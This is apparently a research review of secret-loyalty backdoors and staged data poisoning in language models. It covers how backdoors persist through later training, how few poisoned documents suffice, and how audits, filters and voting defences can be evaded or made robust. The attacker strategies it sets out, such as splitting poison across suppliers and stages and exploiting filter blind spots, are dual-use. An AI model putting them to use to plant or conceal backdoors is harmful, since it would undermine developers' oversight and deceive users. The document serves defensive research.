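In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues (2026) discuss models that covertly advance the interests of a particular actor, such as a state or a company executive. They argue that inspecting content is not enough to find the poison behind such a model, because an attacker could split the poison between pretraining and post-training (all the later stages), and it may then look innocuous at each stage.

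The mechanism they have in mind is unexpected generalization, in which a model trained on narrow and unobjectionable data picks up a much broader trait. For example, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on 600 requests for the name of a bird, each containing a particular user name and answered with a historical name no longer in use. At most 10.0% of the models' replies to that user on general questions then had a 19th-century persona. After the researchers added 20,000 requests from other users, answered with modern bird names, the figure rose to 71.9% for Qwen3-8B and 77.3% for Gemma-3-4b-it. A reviewer would find nothing wrong with either set, since both consist of real bird names. But the researchers used both sets in a single fine-tuning run, not in separate training stages, and a 19th-century persona is very different from loyalty to a foreign government.

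The claim about pretraining is a hypothesis. Kwon and colleagues include pretraining "priming", in which an early stage prepares the model for a later one, among the attacks whose feasibility researchers should investigate. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of the same paper, lists multi-stage poisoning among the attacks still to be tested. Sanderson and colleagues do not poison the pretraining data, and they leave the question of how such poison would interact with poison added later to future work.

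Such an attack would work only if the pretraining part lasted until the later part arrived. Studies of unsplit poison offer some evidence on whether it would, but their results conflict with the clean-DPO result. Hu and colleagues poisoned only pretraining and then trained the models on clean data. In their largest model (4 billion parameters), the attack success rate was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after a final stage of rule-based reinforcement learning. A second trigger, a rare string of characters, worked far less often but was almost as persistent, with success rates of 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5% after the same stages.

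Both groups took their preference pairs from HH-RLHF, so the choice of dataset doesn't explain why DPO removed one backdoor and barely touched the other. The difference in payload might explain it. The HH-RLHF pairs teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, which is the behaviour that the backdoor of Sanderson and colleagues overturns. The pairs have little to do with the command-line tasks on which the backdoor of Hu and colleagues appears. The amount of poison also differs. Hu and colleagues used up to 100 million poisoned tokens (0.1% of 100 billion), while Sanderson and colleagues used a few dozen fine-tuning examples. Neither group varied these factors separately, but if the payload is the reason, clean preference training protects only against the behaviours its data cover.

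Evidence on model size is just as mixed. In the experiments of Hu and colleagues, the final success rate with the more effective trigger rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* reports the opposite trend for poison that made models favour one named entity over another. In a model of 65 million parameters, the strongest dose shifted the model's preference by 18.6 percentage points before clean fine-tuning and 7.4 points afterwards, so about 40% of the effect remained. In models of 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters, less than 15% remained. Retaining a slight bias is different from retaining a command triggered by a specific input, and all of these models are far smaller than commercial ones.

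### Later work on survival and defence

Two studies from October 2026 examine related threats, in which the attacker supplies a finished model and the developer trains it further on clean data. Neither repeats the split of poison between fine-tuning and preference data.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, measured how much of an inherited backdoor survives in models that fix software bugs. The backdoor made the model send a user's credentials to an attacker, and it started at a 100% success rate. Clean fine-tuning cut this to 8%, 20% and 7% in models of 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the models for solving the task, left the rates at 7%, 20% and 8%. In a second test, where the trigger came as early as possible in the task, the rate for the largest model rose from 6% to 12%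 during reinforcement learning, a difference of only six prompts, since each test used 100.

These results fit the idea that later training removes a backdoor mainly when the training objective conflicts with the payload. A reward for fixing bugs doesn't directly penalise leaking credentials when a rare trigger appears. Safety training can also fail to remove a backdoor. Zhan and colleagues cite *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues, in which backdoors that inserted vulnerabilities into code remained active through PPO with rewards for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The clean PPO runs of Sanderson and colleagues, which removed the backdoor almost completely, may therefore be a favourable case for the defender.

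*Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (Lee, Patil and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence for a related problem, in which a model behaves safely on release and turns harmful only after the customer fine-tunes it on ordinary data. Like the parts of a staged attack, the model passes inspection before the next training stage makes it harmful.

Their defence relies on such a model having to behave safely at first to avoid suspicion. Before fine-tuning, the defender gives the model a set of harmful requests, records its responses and has it write a harmless version of each request. During fine-tuning, the defender previews each update to the model's weights and penalizes it if it would make a recorded safe response less likely on the harmful request or more likely on the harmless version. In tests, the defence reduced the share of agents' actions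 that were harmful from as much as 93.9% to at most 14.2%. For text-only models, the rate of harmful responses fell from as much as 92.5% to at most 2.0%.

This approach is relevant to staged poisoning because it is based on changes in behaviour between stages, so nobody has to identify the poisoned examples. But it needs a list of harmful requests that covers the relevant behaviour. It would also probably miss the split attack of Sanderson and colleagues, because their poisoned models still refused harmful requests that lacked the trigger, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot include it in the listed requests.

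## Can inspecting the documents find the parts?

An auditor who reads training documents has to come across the poisoned ones and then recognise them. In pretraining data even the first step is hard, because very few documents can be enough to create a backdoor.

### How rare the poison can be

The main evidence comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens of text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random into each training set. The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a trigger. It failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

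Earlier studies assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the corpus, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, that would be 260 million tokens. The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so they totaled 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of that model's training data.

A realistic attack might need more than 250 documents. The backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted in pretraining did not persist through later training. Hu and colleagues' backdoor did persist, but they used up to 100 million poisoned tokens. The 250 documents were also easy to recognise, since each contained several hundred tokens of gibberish. Souly and colleagues leave data filtering to future work.

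Suppose an auditor reads a random sample of the largest corpus. If documents average 1,000 tokens, it holds N = 260 million of them. The chance that n random draws miss all k poisoned documents is

(1 − k/N)ⁿ ≈ e^(−nk/N).

For this chance to be 5%, n must be about 3.0 × N/k. With k = 250, the auditor must read about 3.1 million documents, which would take one person about 26 years of full-time work at one minute each. For a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, the sample grows to about 120 million documents, assuming that 250 poisoned documents are still enough at that scale.

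Now suppose the 250 documents are two sets of 125, and the auditor has to see at least one from each set to understand the attack. The chance of that is roughly (1 − e^(−125n/N))², and raising it to 95% takes a sample of about 7.6 million documents. This split helps the attacker against random sampling only if each part looks innocent on its own. If a document from either set is suspicious enough to start an investigation, 3.1 million is still enough, because the auditor needs to find only one of the 250.

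Splitting can help in another way even when every poisoned document is of the same kind. Since 100 documents failed and 250 worked, a developer who trains a small test model on each supplier's data separately might pass two deliveries of 125 that would plant a backdoor together. (Souly and colleagues did not test 125.)

Spreading the poison out over training does not seem to weaken it. When Souly and colleagues varied how often poisoned batches appeared in the training of an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model, the success rate depended mainly on the total number of poisoned examples the model had seen. Packing many of them into one batch made the attack less efficient. If 250 documents fall at random across 1,000 deliveries of data, about 78% of the deliveries contain none and most of the others contain exactly one, so an auditor looking for repetition within a delivery would usually find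 nothing to compare.

### How accurate a filter would have to be

Nobody has to rely on samples, because an automatic filter can read the whole corpus. The limit is then the filter's accuracy. If it catches a share r of the poisoned documents, an attacker who needs k survivors must supply

k / (1 − r)

documents. At a catch rate of 99%, 250 becomes 25,000, and at 99.9% it becomes 250,000.

Banerjee and Aarne apply this to a hypothetical model with 5 trillion parameters and 100 trillion training tokens. They estimate that if filtering removes 99.9% of the poisoned documents, the attacker needs 287 million poisoned tokens, or 0.00029% of the corpus. If it removes 99%, 29 million are enough. These estimates assume 1,150 tokens per document. Using the average that Souly and colleagues report would raise the 287 million to 420 million. Banerjee and Aarne also assume that 250 surviving documents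 are still enough for a model nearly 400 times larger than any in the experiments.

These figures show that even against a very accurate filter, the attacker needs to fill only a tiny share of the corpus. They are a less reliable estimate of the attacker's effort, because the formula assumes that the filter's chance of catching each document is independent of the others. Real filters tend to miss the same kinds of text repeatedly. A filter that catches 99.9% of mixed test poison may catch none of one particular kind, and an attacker who uses that kind needs only the original 250 documents. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want developers to keep their filtering methods secret. They also suggest planting known malicious samples to check that the filters still work, although this measures the catch rate only for the kinds of poison the developer plants.

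A filter can stop an attack that needs several parts by catching just one of them. If the attack fails without part A, removing nearly all copies of A is enough, however harmless part B looks. The attacker can respond by supplying more copies of A, but that makes A easier to notice.

The estimate also leaves out false alarms, as Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge. If a filter caught all 250 poisoned documents in the corpus of 260 million and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the clean ones, it would flag about 260,000 documents, and fewer than one in a thousand of them would be poisoned. The developer could discard them all and lose 0.1% of the data, which is reasonable if the losses don't fall mostly on one valuable kind of text, such as computer code. But if the developer discards the documents without recognising the poison, nobody learns that an attack took place. That matters more than usual with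 a staged attack, because nobody would then look for the other parts.

### A language model as the reader

The most direct substitute for a human reader is a language model. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger trained models to encourage users with extreme views to take harmful action, including political violence, in favour of one politician. They diluted the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They then drew 100 conversations at random from each mix and gave them one at a time to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. They asked it to rate how concerning each conversation was as training data, from 1 to 5, without hinting at the attack.

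| Poison in the mix | Poisoned conversations expected in 100 | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, truly poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12.5 | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | about 6.3 | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | about 3.1 | 3 | 1 |

The judge missed more than half of the poisoned conversations, even though many of them openly encouraged violence. The three samples should have contained about 22 poisoned conversations between them, and only nine received the top rating. Lamerton and Roger rightly emphasise that most of the top-rated conversations in the first two mixes were poisoned, and that even at the lowest level a single flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation.

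The true number missed is uncertain. The samples are small, each may contain more or fewer poisoned conversations than expected, and some of the missed ones may have been rated 4. The attack's training data also included conversations in which the model refuses, which train it to act only for the right politician and the right kind of user. The poison percentages may include these refusals, which contain little for the judge to flag. They serve the same purpose as the incomplete-trigger examples in a composite attack and look just as harmless.

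A catch rate of about 40% is enough to discover an attack that uses tens of thousands of conversations. It would do little to remove the poison, because the attacker could make up for the loss by supplying 1.7 times as much.

It is also a poor guide to rarer poison. The judge gave its top rating to two clean conversations in each sample, or about 2% of the clean ones. If the same rates applied to 250 poisoned documents among 260 million, the judge would flag about 100 poisoned documents and 5.6 million clean ones. This is only a rough estimate, because web pages differ from chatbot conversations and the false-alarm rate is based on only six cases. Sampling 100 items would also do little to detect the split attack of Sanderson and colleagues, because about 69% of such samples would contain none of the attack's 90 poisoned fine-tuning examples.

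### Filters that look for statistical traces

Other filters look for traces that poison leaves in word counts, a model's internal activity or the way a model learns, rather than assessing what a document means.

The simplest filter compares how often each word or phrase appears in the suspect data and in a trusted reference, then flags documents that contain the unusually common ones. This works if the attacker repeats a distinctive phrase often enough to stand out, but a phrase that appears in only 250 web pages out of 260 million does not stand out by its count alone. ONION, the fluency filter, can catch a trigger that is not repeated, but only if it looks out of place.

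Activation clustering, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses a model trained on the suspect data. The defender records the model's internal activity on each example and sorts examples with the same label into groups. A separate group may consist of poison, since the model reaches the same answer there for a different reason. Spectral signatures, from Tran, Li and Madry in the same year, replace the grouping with a score. If h is the list of internal activity values for an example, h̄ is the average over all examples with that label, and v is the direction in which the examples vary most, the score is

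s = ((h − h̄) · v)².

The defender removes the examples with the highest scores. Both methods need enough poison to form a visible group or to influence the direction v.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, propose a filter that scores each example separately. For each one, they calculate the gradient, which is the change in the model's weights that would make the given answer more likely. They look only at the gradient for the last layer, which turns the model's internal activity into words. They then break this gradient down into its main directions and measure how evenly its strength is spread among the 16 strongest:

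H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₁₆ log p₁₆) / log 16,

where p₁ to p₁₆ are the shares of the 16 directions. H is near 0 when one direction dominates and 1 when all are equal. Their explanation is that a clean example mostly reinforces what the model already does, whereas a poisoned one has to preserve the normal task and also teach the link between trigger and payload, so it pushes in more directions at once. The filter removes examples with a high H. It sets the threshold in the valley between the clean and poisoned peaks, or at a fixed value of about 0.7 if there are no clear peaks.

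Zhao and colleagues tested the filter on four question-answering datasets with four kinds of trigger, usually with 10% of the examples poisoned. It caught every poisoned example in all 16 combinations, and the attack success rate after training on the filtered data was 0%. False alarms varied widely. On WebQA, nearly half of the removed examples were clean, so the filter discarded roughly a tenth of the clean data. Checking an example took 20 to 50 milliseconds with a 7-billion-parameter model, so speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle. But the tests cover only fine-tuning, and Zhao and colleagues say that pretraining needs further work. With 250 poisoned documents among millions, there would be no second peak to help set the threshold.

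HARVEY, a method from Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, relies on models learning poison more easily than clean data. It works in four steps:

1. Train a model on all the data, then treat the half that it has learned best as suspect.
2. Train a new model to learn the suspect examples and unlearn the rest. Use it to choose a new suspect set, and repeat until the model knows the backdoor much better than the ordinary task.
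3. Use an earlier version of that model, which still knows something about the ordinary task, to rescue clean examples from the suspect set.
4. Train the final model on everything that is no longer suspect.

Zhao and Wressnegger's method, HARVEY, measures how well a model has learned an example using a loss of C × (1 − p), where p is the probability that the model gives to the example's label and C is a constant. Because this loss always lies between 0 and C, HARVEY can split the data at C/2 without knowing how much of it is poisoned. It caught about 99.7% of the poison on average and brought every attack's success rate below 2%. All the tests used image classifiers, mostly with 10% of the data poisoned.

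In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) note that most filters assess each example separately, although poisoned examples work together. They argue that an attacker can make every image and caption look plausible, but that the attack fails unless the poisoned examples push the model in a common direction. Their filter looks for signs of this across the corpus. For instance, if the same phrase accompanies many unrelated images, the captions will resemble each other much more than the images do. The filter ranks all examples by several such measures and removes those near the top of more than one ranking. Across 19 attack configurations, it removed an average of 98.4% of the poison. However, it failed against some attacks designed to evade it, and it also removed data from corpora that contained no poison.

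The table compares the results. Zhao, Xu and colleagues tested their own filter alongside two clustering filters, CUBE, which groups examples by internal activity, and GraCeFul, which groups them by gradient. For these two filters and GradSentry, the last column is calculated from the published catch rates and F1 scores. An F1 score combines the catch rate with the share of flagged data that is really poison.

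| Filter | Test data | Poison caught | Flagged data that was really poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | Conversations, 3–12.5% poison | 32–48% of the expected number | 33–71% |
| CUBE | Questions and answers, 10% poison | 98–100% | 19–55% |
| GraCeFul | Questions and answers, 10% poison | 89–100% | 100% |
| GradSentry | Questions and answers, 10% poison | 100% | 54–99.8% |
| HARVEY | Images, mostly 10% poison | 98.5–100% | 50–99.5% |
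| TraceGuard | Images with text | 98.4% on average | Also removed 5.4% of clean data |

An attack's success depends on how many poisoned examples remain, so a filter with a high catch rate can still leave enough for the attack to work. In *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (2026), a filter for spoken commands removed over 98% of the poison in most scenarios and at most 8% of the clean recordings. But a few dozen poisoned recordings were enough to make the attack success rate rise sharply, and removing 99% of the poison in one test still left 54.

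Nearly all these tests also used far more poison than a careful attacker would need. When Zhao and colleagues lowered the poisoned share to between 1% and 5%, GradSentry still caught all the poison, but it also flagged clean data, so its average F1 score was 82.4%. The two clustering filters did substantially worse. Even 1% is about 10,000 times the share in the example with 250 poisoned documents.

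### How dividing the poison would affect these filters

None of these results comes from poison split across sources, dates or training stages. GradSentry comes closest, because one of the four attacks it was tested against was the composite attack of Huang and colleagues. It caught all of that poison on all four datasets. But each poisoned example contained every key together with the payload, so the filter never had to detect a part on its own. All four attacks also had the same payload, a misleading sentence with a malicious link at the end of the answer. The filter may have been responding to that sentence as much as to any trigger, and a text search for the link would have found every poisoned example. The six attacks used to test HARVEY all had undivided poison, the overt conversations of Lamerton and Roger were complete in themselves, and TraceGuard is designed for poison that arrives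 in a single corpus.

We can therefore only infer how dividing the poison would affect each filter. Clustering should work worst if the developer filters each delivery separately, because a group of poisoned examples that is detectable in the whole corpus may be too small to detect in any one delivery. Pooling the deliveries before filtering would fix this with little extra work if the parts resemble each other. If they don't, they may form several small groups or none.

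GradSentry should be less sensitive to the number of deliveries, since it scores each example separately. But it could miss parts that contain neither a trigger nor a payload. The number lists of Clarke and colleagues, for example, don't appear to teach anything unusual. Whether their gradients would still reveal them is an open question, but it would be fairly easy to test.

HARVEY relies on the doubtful assumption that models learn poison easily. Lamerton and Roger found that a backdoor with a fixed trigger and a fixed response reached a 100% success rate within 900 training examples. Their secret loyalty, which depended on the user's intentions and produced varied responses, needed the full training set of about 60,000 conversations to reach about 70%. Poison that teaches a complicated behaviour this gradually would probably not stand out as easy to learn. The number lists that had no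 effect on their own are a more extreme case, since they would give a reference model no backdoor to learn.

TraceGuard's reasoning fits staged poisoning best. If the parts must work together, their combined effect on training should in principle be detectable, even when each part looks harmless. But in practice the filter searches for repeated phrases and mismatched neighbours, so it too depends on the parts having something visible in common. It also needs image-text pairs, so it would have to be redesigned for plain text.

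Several defences try to avoid these assumptions by comparing the suspect data with a small set of examples that the defender trusts, but they then depend on that set being clean. *SAGE* (2026) cites tests of five such defences in which performance collapsed when less than 1% of the trusted set was poisoned. For one detector, a single poisoned image among 100 made the results worse than random. A developer who gets trusted examples from the same suppliers as the rest of the data risks this failure, which is one reason to keep records of where data came from.

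Filters can also fail on innocent-looking poison that hasn't been split into parts. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes data-level defences as largely ineffective when poisoned examples look statistically normal. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report in *Phantom Transfer* that some poisoned data survived all 11 data-level defences they tested. These results cover particular filters, and showing that every possible filter must fail would require an impossibility theorem.

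Content checks are therefore most useful against staged attacks in which at least one part is openly harmful or the parts share something visible, such as a phrase or a link. Sanderson and colleagues' split attack has both features, but only someone who can search both datasets can use the shared phrase to connect the parts. Giving one team access to both datasets can conflict with other security advice. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that separate teams build different filters so that no insider understands the whole system, though they note that this lowers productivity and may produce worse filters. A developer could follow that advice and still send all flagged documents to one place, where an investigator could look for a phrase, link or supplier that appears in more than one dataset.

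## What can statistics and theory guarantee about combinations?

An auditor with no suspicious phrase or link to search for can still count how often document attributes occur together. An attribute is anything a program can check for, such as a word, a topic or a type of request.

### Counting attributes together

Suppose that in clean data, attributes A and B each occur in 10% of documents and occur together in 1%, as they would if they were independent. In the suspect data, each still occurs in 10% of documents, but 3% contain both. The counts for 10,000 documents are as follows.

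| Documents containing | Clean data | Suspect data |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 100 | 300 |
| A only | 900 | 700 |
| B only | 900 | 700 |
| Neither | 8,100 | 8,300 |

In each dataset, 1,000 documents contain A and 1,000 contain B, so the suspect data pass separate checks for A and B. But a joint check finds 300 suspect documents that contain both, where the auditor expected 100. The standard deviation of that count is about 10, so chance can't plausibly explain the excess.

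Joint counts are most useful when the attributes are rare. Suppose the corpus of 260 million documents discussed earlier includes 250 poisoned documents that each contain both A and B. If each attribute occurs in 10% of clean documents, about 2.6 million clean documents contain both, and another 250 are too few to notice. If each occurs in one document in 10,000, about 26,000 clean documents contain A, and 250 more would still look like ordinary variation. But only two or three clean documents should contain both, so the 250 poisoned documents would be obvious in the joint count.

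Attributes of real text are rarely independent. For example, "New" and "York" occur together far more often than their separate frequencies would predict. An auditor therefore has to get the expected joint count from reference data they trust.

The auditor also doesn't know which attributes to combine. With 10,000 attributes, there are about 50 million pairs and 167 billion triples. A test that wrongly flags one clean pair in 1,000 would produce about 50,000 false alarms across all the pairs. The simplest fix is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable chance of any false alarm by the number of tests. To keep that chance at 5% across all the pairs, each test may wrongly flag a clean pair only about once in a billion times. In the example above, the auditor would then flag the pair only if the joint count reached about 165, and 300 is still well above that. For three such attributes,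 the expected count is 10 and the threshold is about 41. A triple must therefore be about four times as common as expected to be flagged, while a pair needs to be only about 1.7 times as common.

Counting how often parts A and B appear in the same document won't reveal the poisoning if some poisoned documents contain only A and others only B, because the number containing both doesn't change. The auditor would have to count across larger units, such as all documents from one website, account or supplier, which requires knowing where each document came from.

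Even a successful joint check finds only unusual combinations. It might well flag Clarke and colleagues' number lists, but an unusual combination of a user name and a number task isn't evidence of harm.

### A backdoor can look like an ordinary feature

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that nobody can distinguish a backdoor trigger from a natural feature of the data without assumptions about the clean data or the attack.

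They support this with examples. In one, they pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to another picture then pushed a model trained on this data towards answering "cat", although every altered training image was a fairly plausible cat in a hat. In another, they left the training data unchanged, and adding a tennis ball to a picture was enough to make an ordinary ImageNet model answer "tennis ball". There is therefore no principled basis for a detector to flag the hats but not the tennis balls.

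This means that every detector relies on some assumption, but it doesn't prove that detection must fail. An attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it. Clustering filters, for instance, assume that poisoned and clean examples form separate groups inside the model.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with a certain feature (roughly, how strongly it favours their labels) when exactly k training examples contain that feature. The feature's strength is the effect of adding one more:

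s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

If p poisoned examples create a working backdoor, g must be low at 0 and high at p, so the strength must be large at some point between 0 and p. If another feature with the same number of examples were stronger, it would make a better trigger than the planted one, and there would be no reason for a defence to single out the planted one.

To measure strength, they trained 100,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. They did this for eight poisoned versions of the dataset. In seven of them, the backdoor's measured strength separated poisoned from clean examples almost perfectly, with a ROC-AUC of at least 0.97. In the eighth, the ROC-AUC was only 0.61. That version contained so much poison that models trained on half of it already learned the backdoor fully, and adding one more poisoned example changed nothing. Training on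 random 30% subsets instead raised the ROC-AUC to 0.99.

Those figures test the assumption using knowledge of which examples were poisoned. Without that knowledge, the detection algorithm scored between 0.74 and 0.96. After it removed the most suspicious 10% or 20% of the data, retrained models classified at least 83% of triggered images correctly in all eight versions. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

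They did not test a divided backdoor. Whether one would satisfy the assumption probably depends on which data the auditor pools. The formula Clarke and colleagues fitted to their number lists gives a rough idea. With their illustrative constants and no clean lists, doubling the poison from 2,500 to 5,000 examples leaves the fraction of the trait that comes through at about 0.03, so the poison has almost no strength. With 50,000 clean lists in the same pool, the same doubling raises the fraction from 0.61 to 0.75. An auditor could therefore find the poison by measuring strength in the pooled data, but would see nothing by examining the poisoned batch alone.

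Pooling may not be enough if the attack has a sharp threshold, as the attack in Souly and colleagues' experiments may. A random half of a corpus with 250 poisoned documents would contain about 125 of them, which may be too few to have a measurable effect. The auditor would have to repeat the measurement with several subset sizes, and training 100,000 large language models is infeasible even for one size.

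There is also evidence that backdoors don't always stand out as strong. In *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) found that models learned some of seven kinds of poisoned image faster than clean images and others more slowly. Speed of learning is not the same as strength as defined above, but a feature that models learn slowly is unlikely to be the strongest.

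They then put several attacks into the same dataset. On a set of traffic-sign pictures, a single-pixel trigger failed completely by itself but succeeded more than 90% of the time when other attacks were present, an accidental example of poison that works only in combination. The six existing defences they tested left average attack success rates of 64.5% on CIFAR-10 and 84.3% on the traffic signs. Their own defence, which compares how the model learns each example with how it learns 250 trusted ones, reduced the averages to 8.0% and 10.3%. It discards 40% of the training data to do so.

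### What cryptography proves

In some settings, there is a proof that no efficient detector exists. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a client who pays an outside company to train a classifier. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, they prove two results about a dishonest company:

- It can add a backdoor to any classifier that a client who can only query the model cannot detect. Without the secret key, it is computationally infeasible to find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ.
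- For two simple types of network, it can plant a backdoor that stays undetectable even when the client has the full model and the training data.

For the simple networks, the company trains on the agreed data with the agreed algorithm and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. An audit would correctly find nothing wrong with the corpus. The result is a good reason to verify the training process as well as the data, but it doesn't show that poisoned data can be undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that data poisoning would probably not meet their standard for undetectability, because statistical filters can detect its traces. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, have since extended the stronger kind of undetectability to pre-trained image classifiers, again with an attacker who edits the model directly.

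*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on how well an attacker can hide the rule that decides whether an input activates a backdoor. If the rule reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples, the training procedure must have learned it from those examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples of triggered and untriggered inputs can run the same procedure and learn the rule too, so poisoning can't install a rule that is computationally infeasible for that defender to reconstruct.

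Kaneko tested this on composite triggers made of one to ten strings, using language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker and the defender both needed more examples as the number of strings grew. On a scale from 30 to 10,000 examples in six steps, the defender needed either the same number as the attacker or one step more.

That defender received correctly labelled examples. In a harder test, the defender had to find likely triggers with an inversion tool and label them by observing the backdoored model. This required nothing extra for one or two strings and about one more step for three to eight. With ten strings, most attempts failed within 10,000 examples. So extra keys mainly make it harder to obtain examples of the trigger. Once the defender has those examples, working out the rule is about as hard as planting it was.

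This limits how much the theorem can help an audit. A developer who doesn't suspect a backdoor has no triggered examples to learn from, and Kaneko explicitly distinguishes reconstructing a trigger from detecting that one exists. The theorem also assumes that the poisoned training inputs resemble the inputs used to test the backdoor. It probably doesn't cover the number lists of Clarke and colleagues, because their model was trained on number sequences and then answered ordinary questions.

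Sometimes a defender can remove a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that adds numbers but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u and has the program compute x + u and y − u, then add the two results. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even if the program always gets x + y itself wrong. This works because addition relates the answer for one input to the answers for others. The paper's proofs cover tasks whose correct answers have similarly simple mathematical structure, such as those close to a linear or polynomial function. Answering questions in English has no known structure of this kind.

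### Voting among models trained on separate data

Another way to defend without recognising the poison is to limit how much any one training example can influence the final answer. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into k partitions, assigning each example by a hash of its content. It trains a separate model on each partition and lets the models vote. Adding or removing one example changes only one partition, so it changes at most one vote.

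Suppose 25 models classify a message, and 17 vote "safe" and 8 vote "harmful". In the worst case, each poisoned example turns one "safe" vote into a "harmful" one, which narrows the gap by two. Four poisoned examples leave the vote at 13 to 12, and a fifth could reverse it. In general, the number of added or removed examples that cannot change the answer is

⌊(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) ÷ 2⌋,

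where the brackets mean rounding down and the rule for breaking ties can cost one vote of the gap. The gap is at most k, so the guarantee can never exceed k/2. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a removal and an addition.

The bound depends on how many examples are poisoned, not on what they contain. Four harmless-looking parts from four suppliers are therefore no more dangerous to the vote than four openly harmful documents. The bound can also cover backdoors, but *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that this requires a trigger that would not fool models trained on clean data. The defender must also compute the bound from the votes on the triggered input, because a wide margin on ordinary inputs may disappear when the trigger is present.

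Accuracy falls because each model learns from only a fraction of the data. The last column below shows how many images can be added or removed with half the test images still both correctly classified and covered by the guarantee.

| Dataset | Partitions | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (60,000 images) | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
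| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Traffic signs (39,209 images) | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000 images) | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |

On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of partitions from 50 to 250 reduced the guarantee. Each model then trained on only about 200 images, and their predictions differed too often to produce wide margins.

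Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, argue that some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable. They conjecture that if a task takes at least n clean examples to learn, no defence can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N. The intuition is that with about N/n poisoned examples, a random sample large enough to learn from will typically contain at least one of them. They prove the conjecture for several simple classification problems.

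If the conjecture is right, voting over partitions is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, and the way to improve it is to find models that learn from less data. That is discouraging for language models. If some skill takes a million documents to learn, a corpus of 260 million could tolerate only a few hundred poisoned ones, which is about as many as Souly and colleagues needed to plant a backdoor. (The conjecture leaves out constant factors, so this is only a rough comparison.)

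### Limiting an attack by its dates

A bound on the number of poisoned documents gives little protection when an attacker can cheaply post more of them. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, therefore measure attacks by time. They count in periods, such as months, and define

earliness = end of data collection − earliest poisoned date + 1,

duration = latest poisoned date − earliest poisoned date + 1.

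If an attacker posts one part in January and another in October, and collection ends in December, the attack has an earliness of 12 months and a duration of 10.

Their defence trains a new model every month on the most recent n months of data, and the latest k models vote. An attack lasting τ months can affect at most τ + n − 1 of these models, however many documents it contains. If n is 1 and 24 models split 20 to 4, the majority still wins by at least 13 to 11 after a seven-month attack. Training each model on a longer stretch of data weakens this guarantee, because the same attack can then affect more models.

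They tested the method by sorting HuffPost headlines into 41 news categories, using 71 months of data from between 2012 and 2017. With 24 models, each trained on one month of data, they could guarantee correct answers for a sizeable share of headlines against attacks that began no more than 8 to 11 months before data collection ended, or that lasted no more than 6 to 9 months. Even without an attack, a single model trained on the latest month was right only 54% of the time, so guaranteeing a sizeable share of its correct answers still leaves most headlines without a guarantee.

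A long staged campaign falls outside these limits because duration includes the gaps between parts. Two parts posted 18 months apart have a duration of 19 months, even if the attacker was active on only two days. No vote of 24 models can guarantee an answer against such a campaign, because every month in between must be counted as poisoned too.

In practice, the defence might still work. If each model trains on one month of data, two parts posted in different months never enter the same model, and an attack that needs both would probably fail. The attack could succeed if both parts appeared in most months, or if each model trained on enough months to include both.

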